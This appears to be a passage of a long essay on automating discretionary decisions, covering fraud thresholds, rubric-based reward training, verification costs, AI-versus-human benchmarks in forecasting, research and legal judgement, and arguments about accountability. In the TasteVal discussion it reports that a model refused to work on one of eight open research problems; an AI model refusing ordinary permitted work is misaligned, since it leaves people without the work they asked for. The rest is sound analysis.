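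If the agency buys software with the threshold preset to 0.5 and leaves it there, it gives equal weight to wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment and losing the same payment to a cheat, though perhaps nobody at the agency believes these errors are equally bad.

The agency could investigate part of *H*. It could find out how many honest claimants miss their rent when it stops a payment for three weeks, and how many of those lose their homes. It could also predict this for each claimant and set a higher threshold for people without savings. But it would still have to say how much public money it is willing to lose to prevent one wrongful eviction. Two careful officials could give different figures, so choosing one is a decision. Once someone with the authority to set *H* and *L* has done so, the agency can calculate whether to stop a claim with a given *p*.

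Better predictions make the threshold less important. At a probability of 0.99, the agency should stop the payment unless *H* is more than 99 times *L*. At 0.01, it should pay unless *L* is more than 99 times *H*. Officials whose estimates of *H* differ by a factor of ten will usually agree about claims like these, so they would rarely disagree if a predictor put nearly every claim close to 0 or 1. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about a bank that screens card payments. If the bank knows that a payment is fraudulent, it can refuse it without knowing how much worse approving it would have been.

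This works for the bank because everybody agrees that refusing a fraudulent payment is better than approving it. When the facts are certain, nobody has to say how much better one outcome is than another, but someone still has to say which is better. Services Australia was certain of Davdar's age and the size of the debt, but it still had to decide whether to recover the money. Even when fraud is proven, the agency might prosecute, add a penalty, recover the money slowly or let a frightened first offender off with a warning, and raising *p* from 0.99 to 1 won't help it choose.

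Full automation therefore requires someone to settle the payoffs in advance. Agrawal and colleagues think self-driving cars are possible because engineers find it relatively easy to specify what the car should do once it can recognise a situation. They speculate that machines will suit the most common situations, because people have already worked out the best response. Machines may also suit the rarest situations, since nobody can predict those well enough to improve on a cautious default, and a machine can follow a default as well as a person can. People would handle the situations in between, which a machine can predict but which come up too seldom for anyone to have settled the response.

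### Answers that a program can check

Training a program on examples requires some way to detect its errors. For faces, the labels on the photographs provide this. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If another program can do the scoring, developers can train the model on a huge number of attempts without anyone reading them. The scoring program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run a set of tests on a piece of software. Reinforcement learning with this kind of automatic scoring is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that its usefulness depends on having a correct answer to check against.

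Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check the completed grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

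Someone can often make checking easier by doing work in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but a programmer who has written thorough tests can run them on any number of attempts. Wei lists five conditions that make a task good for training:

- everyone agrees what good solutions are;
- a checker can verify a solution within seconds;
- it can verify many solutions at once;
- its verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
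- it can rank solutions as better or worse, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has gone on to solve them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a test that is hard to score is unlikely to become a popular benchmark. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have failed or succeeded. His explanation of the mechanism is more convincing. Quick and accurate scores allow a model to make many small corrections, which isn't possible when each verdict takes years.

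The condition about agreement differs from the other four. Engineers can make a checker faster or less noisy, or run more copies of it, but they cannot make people agree about what a good answer is. A benefits office could produce an answer key for a thousand overpayment calculations, and any competent clerk could confirm it. An answer key for a thousand waivers would record what certain officials had thought fair, and a model that learned to match it very accurately would be good at predicting those officials' judgements.

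This also helps explain how automation got past Polanyi's problem. Programmers once needed a rule for doing the task, but now a way of checking the result is often enough. Such a check can exist even when the person doing the task can't state a rule. James Moor's bettor, for example, couldn't explain his method, but anyone could count his winnings.

### Marking without an answer key

Most of what people ask of a language model, such as advice or a summary of a long report, has no answer key. To train models on these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria like those examiners use to mark essays. A grader, often another language model, checks which criteria an answer meets.

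*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking an answer against a key as a special case of scoring with a rubric. A rubric has *k* weighted criteria, and an answer's score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. If *k* is 1 and the only criterion is "matches the known correct answer", the score is 1 or 0 and the rubric is an ordinary checker. The mathematics is sound, but it makes the two methods look more alike than they are. A single criterion of correctness needs no weighing, whereas someone has to choose the weights for several criteria, and different choices can reverse the result.

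Suppose a claimant with a debt asks for advice, and a rubric gives a reply 5 points for explaining that hardship alone will not justify a waiver, 3 for telling her how to apply and 2 for being considerate. A considerate reply that explains the hardship rule but not how to apply scores 7. An equally considerate reply that explains how to apply but not the rule scores 5. Swapping the weights of 5 and 3 would swap these scores, and training would then push the model towards the second kind of reply instead of the first. The weights play the same role as *H* and *L* in the fraud example, and accurate marking on every criterion doesn't show that they were chosen well.

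A rubric contains the judgement of several people. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on subject-matter experts, whose views about what matters then shape the model. The choice of experts also shapes it, and somebody else presumably made that choice. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system called QuRL that, instead of asking experts, assembles a rubric for each question from material on the web. Its standards therefore come partly from people who wrote web pages for some other purpose and didn't know their writing would be used to grade a model's answers.

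The grader adds judgement of its own. Kant's regress applies to "is considerate" as much as to "no vehicles", so however carefully a developer defines the term, the grader still has to decide whether a particular sentence fits it. The list of waiver factors used in Northern Ireland resembles a rubric without weights, except that it ends by letting the official consider anything else that seems relevant. A rubric without a line like that gives a reply no credit for noticing something its author forgot, but adding one leaves the grader to work out what else is relevant.

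Rubrics are still useful for training, and they can improve a model's work on questions that have a correct answer. A simple checker gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that deduct marks for the bad steps. It also reports that combining checkable rewards on closed problems with rubric rewards on open ones worked better than using either alone. Experiments can test how well the resulting models handle open judgements. But a high score shows only that an answer satisfies the rubric, so it gives people who reject the rubric no reason to accept the answer.

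### The cost of checking

Many questions have a correct answer that costs money to find. Suppose the benefits agency, with *L* at 1,000 and *H* at 4,000, can refer a claim to an investigator who will establish the truth for 200. Referral is cheaper than paying the claim when 1,000*p* is more than 200, or *p* is above 0.2. It is cheaper than stopping the claim when 4,000(1 − *p*) is more than 200, or *p* is below 0.95. The agency should therefore pay claims below 0.2, stop those above 0.95 and refer the rest. If an investigation costs more than 800, the agency should never refer a claim and should return to a single threshold of 0.8.

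Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this cost will increasingly determine what AI is good for. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the outcome. It may be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of a check because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting, but an expert's higher wage can outweigh that saving. If one checker has twice another's experience and two and a half times the wage, her check costs 25% more.

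The formula is an assumption, and it assigns a very high cost to a long delay even if the checking itself takes an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever verifies the work remains liable until the outcome is known. That fits an investor with money at stake, but not an official who approves stopping a payment and never hears about it again, since the claimant bears the loss from the delay. If she doesn't appeal, the agency may never learn that her claim was honest. It will then know least about its mistakes among the claims it stops, where it most needs to know whether its predictions are calibrated.

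Catalini and colleagues also propose dividing work into measurable and non-measurable instead of routine and non-routine. They expect machines to take over any task that someone can reduce to a metric, however much training it used to require. Whether this is wise depends on whether anyone can afford to check the results. Together, measurability and affordable checking give four combinations.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
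|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which Catalini and colleagues attribute to users being able to check the output in seconds. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition gives firms a reason to use AI for this work anyway, and errors can build up unnoticed. Two AI systems with similar training may miss the same errors, so using one to check the other saves money but can give false confidence when they agree. The same danger exists in training, when one language model grades another against a rubric.

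Catalini and colleagues disagree with Agrawal and colleagues about what will remain scarce. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools can make full automation less likely, because automation requires someone to specify the payoff judgements beforehand, and a person who can adapt them to the case becomes more valuable as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI systems will increasingly learn to make those judgements themselves, and that the lasting shortage will be of people's time to check the work. A manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent may not have time to check the work of a hundred.

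That reply is persuasive where the truth eventually comes out. An agency that investigates enough claims can learn which were false, and a system trained on those cases may come to outperform the investigators. The formula for the cost of verification does not obviously apply to a waiver, because it includes a feedback delay and the agency will never discover whether it was fair to let a claimant keep the money. Catalini and colleagues seem to recognise such cases, because they list resolving conflicts between values as a human role separate from verifying machine output. An experienced official might still review the waiver, but she would only be giving a second opinion on what is fair.

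## How well machines make open judgements

A common argument for keeping decisions with people is that machines make them badly. On this view, a program can calculate an overpayment but can't weigh hardship against fairness as an experienced official does. This is a claim about ability, so it may be true of one year's programs but not the next year's, and anyone who relies on it has to keep checking it.

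Decisions are hard to evaluate because most have no established correct answer. Some researchers therefore test people and machines on open-ended work with a measurable result, such as forecasting. Good results on these tests show skill, but not skill at choosing between values. Other researchers give judges and language models the same legal case. This task is much closer to a real decision, but when the answers differ, someone still has to judge which is better.

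### Forecasts and experiments

No written rule determines the probability that a government will fall by May, and good forecasters will give different figures, but by June anyone can score their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

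Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous round. As teams, though, the professionals and the bots were practically level, and other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie between AI models and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

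Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. An official deciding whether to waive a debt needs forecasts like that, of what would happen to the claimant if the office recovered the debt and what would happen if it didn't. Only one of those will occur, so nobody can ever score both forecasts.

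Research is a harder test, because a researcher has to choose what to try as well as predict what will happen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test described experiments in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single processor and reported the results. Human experts used the same second system, so neither side gained from being better at programming, and both had a limit of 40 hours of processor time.

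Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best attempt on each problem as the human benchmark. They scored a model by how much processor time it saved. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a result and the model needed 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 2.3, of the 20 models they tested. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

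The figure of 2.3 is much less certain than the fact that the model won. Scores varied widely between problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The models were also weaker at checking their results, which a supervisor would notice. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was wholly new to the research literature in either the models' official submissions or the experts' submissions.

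In all eight problems, the researcher could find out how well a solution scored. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, it would be surprising if knowing the scoring method made no difference.

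Even the harder version had a target, which the models had to guess. Somebody had chosen the problem and defined success before the work began, much as somebody has to put a value on wrongly stopping an honest claim before an agency can use a fraud prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not test the choice of which problems are worth solving. A laboratory could not use more computing time to decide whether to spend its next year making medicines cheaper or safer.

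Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried to test something closer to that choice. Its benchmark TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers' preferences serve as the answer key because there is no outcome to score against. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the key 77% of the time. It also looked for pairs on which researchers agree, which makes the key more reliable but removes many of the real decisions, where good researchers would defend opposite choices.

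### An appeal put to judges and to a language model

The best-known comparison in law began with an experiment that involved no AI. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) studied what influences judges' decisions. They took a real war crimes appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and wrote four versions of it, varying whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide one version (later papers count 31 judges).

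The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) had already reported the same pattern as the model's among 91 students from elite US law schools, whose results were "diametrically opposed" to the judges'.

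Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited. Claude's draft suggested that such a model could be valuable where rules should be applied strictly and emotion might cloud judgement. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

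The human half of this comparison had only 32 judges spread over four versions, or about eight per version. That is enough to notice a gap of 45 percent but not to rule out a moderate effect of precedent. A later experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. It found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings at all. One appeal is not enough to conclude that experienced judges in general temper the law with compassion.

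The experiment also used the car accident case to compare rules with standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance. For example, it may apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A standard, such as applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, leaves the judge to decide what it means in each case. Critics expect such standards to let judges rule in biased ways, as Spamann and Klerman (2023) explain in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. But the experiment found only weak evidence that rules constrained the judges more than standards did.

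Posner and his collaborators later tested AI models on a case of this kind. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports his April 2026 lecture on the results. The human judges had reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing law consistently and made no mistakes.

"No mistakes" has a clear meaning under a rule, where the answer is a determination, but a less clear one under a standard. The experiment counted every departure from the law as an error, but a judge who rejects the most obvious reading of "most significant relationship" may only be using the discretion that the standard allows. A perfect score under a standard could mean that the model judged well, or that it always took the most obvious reading.

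### Whether following precedent is better judgement

The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post column, which says the war crimes result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. Posner leans towards wisdom. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked the audience whether they would want students to be judges.

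That argument is weaker than it sounds. People have many reasons for not wanting students as judges, including their inexperience with witnesses, lawyers and the effects of a ruling, so resembling students in one respect does not make a judge bad. One could equally argue that students have not yet picked up the bad habits of judges.

The briefs in the war crimes appeal concentrated on one point of law, and whether a defendant is likeable has no bearing on what the law means. Letting sympathy influence the ruling is therefore harder to defend than it would be in sentencing, where judges might properly weigh his remorse or his conduct since the war.

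The written reasons also count against the wisdom reading. A judge who thinks that applying the law strictly would be unjust to a defendant can say so, and a higher court can then examine the argument. The judges in the experiment gave reasons that did not mention the defendant. Either they did not know what had influenced them or they preferred not to write it down, and either way no one could hold them accountable for it. Posner worries that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and the same worry applies to the judges he compares it with.

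These results don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made the precedent weak, and a good judge gives a weak precedent limited weight. If the precedent strongly affects a model's decisions, the model may be treating it as binding when it should be only one consideration. Posner and Saran concluded that whether the model was better or worse than the judges may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law "that have stumped scholars for centuries". That seems right for this experiment, though some failures of judgement would be failures under almost any theory of law.

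In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) appear to have found that language models judge cases more rigidly than people do. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short written cases. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

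Many decisions require both kinds of consideration. An Australian official deciding on a waiver must apply the hardship rule and judge what is fair. A model that can handle only one of these would do the job badly, whichever theory of law is correct. But the three models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency at research had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Legal judgement may have improved far more slowly, if at all, but current models may not fail in the same way.

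### When people disagree with each other

A machine's judgements have to be compared with people's actual judgements, which vary more than most organisations realise. *Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) describes a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its staff separately and measures how far their answers differ. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The book also recounts a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three.

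Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should be identical. The insurer's variability was unwanted because nothing justifies charging a client more when a different underwriter handles the case. But the law often deliberately gives judges and officials discretion, and so allows some variation in their decisions.

Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, and the law permits anything from 4 to 8. The judges who gave 2 and 10 years made errors. The other three gave defensible sentences within their discretion. A noise audit would report the whole spread as one figure, which, like the asylum judges' admission rates, doesn't show how much of the variation is error and how much is discretion.

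Variation within one person is easier to classify. Suppose an official waives a debt on Monday and refuses to waive an identical one on Friday. Unless the case is a true tie, she usually can't defend both decisions, and she would probably change one if she saw the two files side by side.

The judges' discretion to give any of the three permitted sentences does not answer every complaint about them, either. The man who got 8 years can say that he would have got 4 in the courtroom next door, for reasons that have nothing to do with him. His judge did nothing wrong and may have no answer, because the complaint is about a system that leaves so wide a range to chance. A machine that gave everyone in his position the same sentence would remove that unfairness, which is an advantage even if nobody can say which sentence is correct.

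*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence in a case. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. It takes this to suggest that models, properly prompted, can sentence more accurately than judges.

The five imaginary judges show what is wrong with this inference. Their sentences average 6 years, and each judge is on average 2.4 years away from that figure. A model that always gives 4 years is 2 years away, so it is closer to the average than the judges typically are. But if the right sentence is 8 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of 2.8. Closeness to the average is good evidence of accuracy only if the judges' errors roughly cancel out. If judges as a group are too lenient or too harsh, a model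 can score well by being wrong in the same direction.

Agreement with one expert is also limited evidence that a machine judges well. Posner graded a large contract law exam and later had ChatGPT grade the same answers. He says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the two sets of grades correlated very highly. This is impressive, because James Moor used essay grading as an example of a task with fuzzy standards. But a correlation compares only rankings and spacing, so a grader who gave every student ten marks fewer than Posner did would correlate perfectly with him. The result also doesn't show whether Posner's grades were good.

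Predictions of a court's rulings can be checked once the court rules. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models predict every case that the US Supreme Court heard argument on and decided on its merits in the term beginning in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects with surprising accuracy, though conventional measures overstated their performance. A lawyer advising a client would want such a model to be as accurate as possible, but the justices could not use it to decide a case, because even a perfect forecast would only match the votes they were going to cast anyway.

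### The same question in different words

Katz and Zamir found that the models' answers varied far less than people's when researchers asked the same question in the same way. People rarely ask questions so uniformly. One official may list a claimant's circumstances while another describes them in a paragraph, and the answer should be the same in both cases.

US courts often ask what an ordinary speaker would take a legal text to mean, and some scholars have proposed asking a language model. One federal appeals judge did so in a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Not ready for the bench* and found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's interpretation. The models' answers also correlated only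 weakly to moderately with people's answers.

This kind of test can be scored without knowing the right answer. The meaning of "landscaping" can't depend on whether the question is yes-or-no or multiple choice, so a model that changes its answer with the format has failed, whatever one thinks the word means. The war crimes experiment also changes one feature and checks whether the answer changes. Its results are less conclusive because people disagree about whether sympathy should affect the answer, whereas nobody thinks the format should.

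Somebody also has to choose the model and word the prompt. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using language models to find the meaning of legal texts exposes the discretionary choices in judging rather than removing them. A judge who tries three phrasings of a prompt exercises discretion in choosing which answer to report, even if producing the answers involved none.

The choice of model can matter more than the wording. A business may find that it would gain by breaking a contract even after compensating the other side. Some legal thinkers regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, and see nothing wrong with breaking it. Others think breaking a promise for profit is immoral. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, put identical cases of this kind to five AI systems and collected 158,388 recommendations. GPT-5 advised breaking the contract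 every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

Telling a model to act as an attorney also changed the advice, but in opposite directions for different families of models. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance made the models about 9 percentage points more likely, on average, to recommend a breach. Whether that response was sensible depends on what the parties meant by the clause. They may have been setting a price for breaking the promise, or they may only have wanted to avoid arguing about damages later.

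If a firm's lawyers all used the same system, a noise audit of their advice would not catch this disagreement. A firm that replaced twenty lawyers with GPT-5 would give perfectly uniform advice on these cases, and one that chose Claude Opus 4.1 would give nearly uniform advice the other way. Each firm would have adopted a position on whether promises bind, possibly without any partner having thought about it. Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a model is unavoidably a normative choice. An agency makes a similar choice when it sets a fraud threshold, but it can see the number it is choosing.

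### What better performance would change

Leading models now match or beat very good people at forecasting and research tasks that can be scored. Both kinds of work require weighing considerations that no rule combines, so the evidence contradicts the general claim that machines judge badly. The evidence on choices between values is thinner, and much of it concerns older models, but it does support some narrower claims. An agency has good reason not to let a model decide waivers if its answer changes with the layout of the form, or if it can't consider both a rule and fairness at once.

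Suppose a later model has neither fault. Its answers don't change with how staff word a case, and they depend only on the facts that officials think should matter. Suppose also that experienced officials prefer its reasons to their colleagues' in blind comparisons. It would then be false that machines judge waivers badly, and anyone who objected only on that ground would have no objection left.

The waiver would still be a decision, because good performance does not close an open question, any more than appointing a wiser official would. Under Moor's distinction between ability and power, someone would still have to give the model the power to waive debts.

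Some people would object to giving a machine that power however well it judged. Posner said of cases close enough to go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ...". His objection is about having someone to argue with afterwards, not about ability, since a person is no better than a program at flipping coins.

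## Why a decision is said to need a responsible person

Posner's wish for a human being to argue with is older than language models. A slide from an IBM presentation in 1979 warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes it in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association. The slide gets from premise to conclusion in one step. A fuller version of the argument, put together from several writers, has four premises:

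1. Reasons do not compel any one answer to an open question.
2. Whoever answers it imposes a choice on other people.
3. Those people have a claim to someone who can give reasons for the choice, reconsider it and bear its consequences.
4. Present machines cannot fill that role.

The conclusion is that a person must make the decision. The argument does not depend on machines choosing badly, so evidence that they choose well does not refute it.

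### Settled questions and who settled them

The first premise resembles von Foerster's postulate that only undecidable questions leave us anything to decide. The argument can accept Dworkin's view that legal questions have right answers, since he still holds judges responsible for their rulings. Davdar's debt is a better counterexample, because the reasons for waiving it were overwhelming. If a program had waived it, hardly anyone would have wanted a person to argue with instead. The premise holds mainly where the reasons are closely balanced or people weigh them differently, so the argument is much weaker for easy decisions.

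Sweeting, in *Undeciding the Decidable*, criticises the postulate for a different reason. It suggests that people are responsible for undecidable questions but not for decidable ones, whereas Sweeting thinks they are responsible in both cases, but for different things. A professional who works under a code of practice is responsible for following it, but not for its contents. If she joins the team that revises the code, she becomes responsible for its contents and for whom it leaves out. In either position she is also responsible for choosing to take part, since she could leave the profession or resign from the team in protest.

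On this view, a question stays settled only while people accept the framework around it. Most people would say that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, as they do in Euclid's geometry, but a triangle drawn on a globe from the North Pole to two points on the equator can have three right angles. Someone who learns this may go back to using Euclid's geometry, but doing so is now a choice. Sweeting also gives the example of the Montreal police, who had no right to strike and protested about their pensions by wearing brightly coloured trousers instead of their uniform. The uniform rule was still clear, but the officers no longer accepted that it settled what they should wear.

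Sweeting believes the most persistent injustices come from frameworks people take for granted. If so, an office that keeps people only for open questions may have nobody left to notice that a rule is producing bad results. A clerk who turns away a dying claimant one day short of the qualifying age can tell her manager that the result was absurd. A program could turn away thousands of claimants without anyone in the office hearing about it. This doesn't mean a person should make every determination, and Sweeting accepts that nobody has time to question every framework before acting. But an agency that replaces its clerks loses the people who saw where its rules went wrong, so it needs someone else to check the rules.

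### Original and derivative decisions

On the second premise, whoever answers an open question imposes a choice on others. A defender of automation can reply that the machine imposes nothing, because the people who set its rules have already chosen. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023), a short competition essay, bases a division of labour on this idea. An original decision sets the terms, as when a university chooses its admissions criteria. A derivative decision carries out an original one, as when tutors judge which applicants best fit the criteria, or a referee applies the rules a sport's governing body has written.

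Suppose a woman in her early twenties comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat young women as low risk for heart problems, so the nurse puts her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. Perhaps nobody is to blame, since even the best guidelines will make some patients wait too long. But if the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh argues, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who followed them correctly. Computers could therefore take over derivative decisions like the nurse's, as long as responsibility traces back to a person willing to accept it. Original decisions, such as what the guidelines should say, should stay with people.

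The nurse made a determination and can pass responsibility back, because the guidelines left him nothing to choose. The tutors do have to choose. If the criterion is "academic potential", one tutor might prefer a candidate with brilliant but erratic essays, and another a candidate with steadily good marks. The committee that wrote the criterion can explain why it cares about potential, but not why one of these candidates was chosen over the other, because it did not make that choice. Alrawashdeh also counts judges' decisions as derivative, although a judge deciding whether a bicycle is a vehicle must settle a question the lawmakers left open.

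Derivative decisions therefore include some judgements that a rule settles and some that it doesn't. Whoever is responsible for the original decision is responsible for the derivative one only as far as the criterion fixes the result. Alrawashdeh partly allows for this, calling the line between the two kinds of decision blurry and saying that responsibility often, but not always, traces back to the original decision.

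When people delegate a decision, the person they delegate it to is normally responsible for how it is made. Parliament answers for giving officials the power to waive debts, and each official answers for how she uses it. If an agency gives that power to a model instead, its director answers for choosing the model. She may have tested it on thousands of old files and approved of the general pattern of its answers, but neither she nor any official considers the individual case when the model refuses someone a waiver.

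### What a correct answer may leave out

Under the third premise, people have a claim to more than a good result. Weizenbaum held a version of this view. In a 1976 passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. But he thought that people ought not to give computers such tasks, because they would always reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

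A correct answer can rest on an unacceptable basis. A court that convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin wrongs him even though the verdict is true. But Weizenbaum would have to show that a computer's basis is always as bad as the coin. The reason he gives is that nobody yet has a way of making computers wise, so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That is a claim about what computers can do, and by writing "now" he concedes that it may stop being true.

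Robbins, in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), argues that machines should not evaluate. In a talk for Science of Intelligence, a research centre in Berlin, Robbins proposed restricting them to descriptions, because anyone who uses evaluative words is also making a claim about how the world ought to be. Under this restriction, a program could report that a claimant has $40 a week left after rent, but only a person could say that recovering a debt from the claimant would be unfair.

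Robbins gives four reasons for leaving evaluation to people: nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, they should not be in a position to change people's values, and present AI cannot supply the considerations that would justify its verdicts. The first reason applies equally to people, since there are no known correct answers against which to check an official's judgements on waivers. The last is hard to maintain for language models, which readily supply such considerations, though perhaps no more truthfully than the judges in the war crimes experiment did.

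The worry about values is more serious. If one model judges every waiver for ten years, "special circumstances" may come to mean whatever the model classifies as special, and new staff will learn the phrase from its output. Officials also shape the meaning of a phrase by using it, but they disagree with one another, which reminds people that the question is open. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum raise a similar worry on a larger scale. They distinguish judgement, which takes imagination and empathy, from "reckoning", which processes data according to predefined rules and goals, and argue that people who mistake reckoning for judgement may eventually let it replace judgement.

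Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that an AI system's decisions would lack something even if they always matched those of human experts. A judge has duties to the defendant in her court, and a doctor to his patient, because of the relationship between them. Susienka thinks these include a duty of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. A judge does this by endorsing a particular sentence for a particular defendant, aware of what it will do to his life. An official who only reads out a system's answer does not bear that weight. According to Susienka, the system cannot bear it either, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.

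Susienka also thinks handing over grave decisions harms the people who hand them over. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty herself has a reason to ask whether the law should allow it, but she may stop asking if she only passes on a result.

The argument has limits, some of which Susienka points out. It applies only to high-stakes decisions, so nobody needs to bear the moral weight of a decision about a $12 overpayment. Susienka would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, as they might after years of biased treatment by the courts. Susienka also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world, though the loss would remain.

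### Better decisions from people or machines

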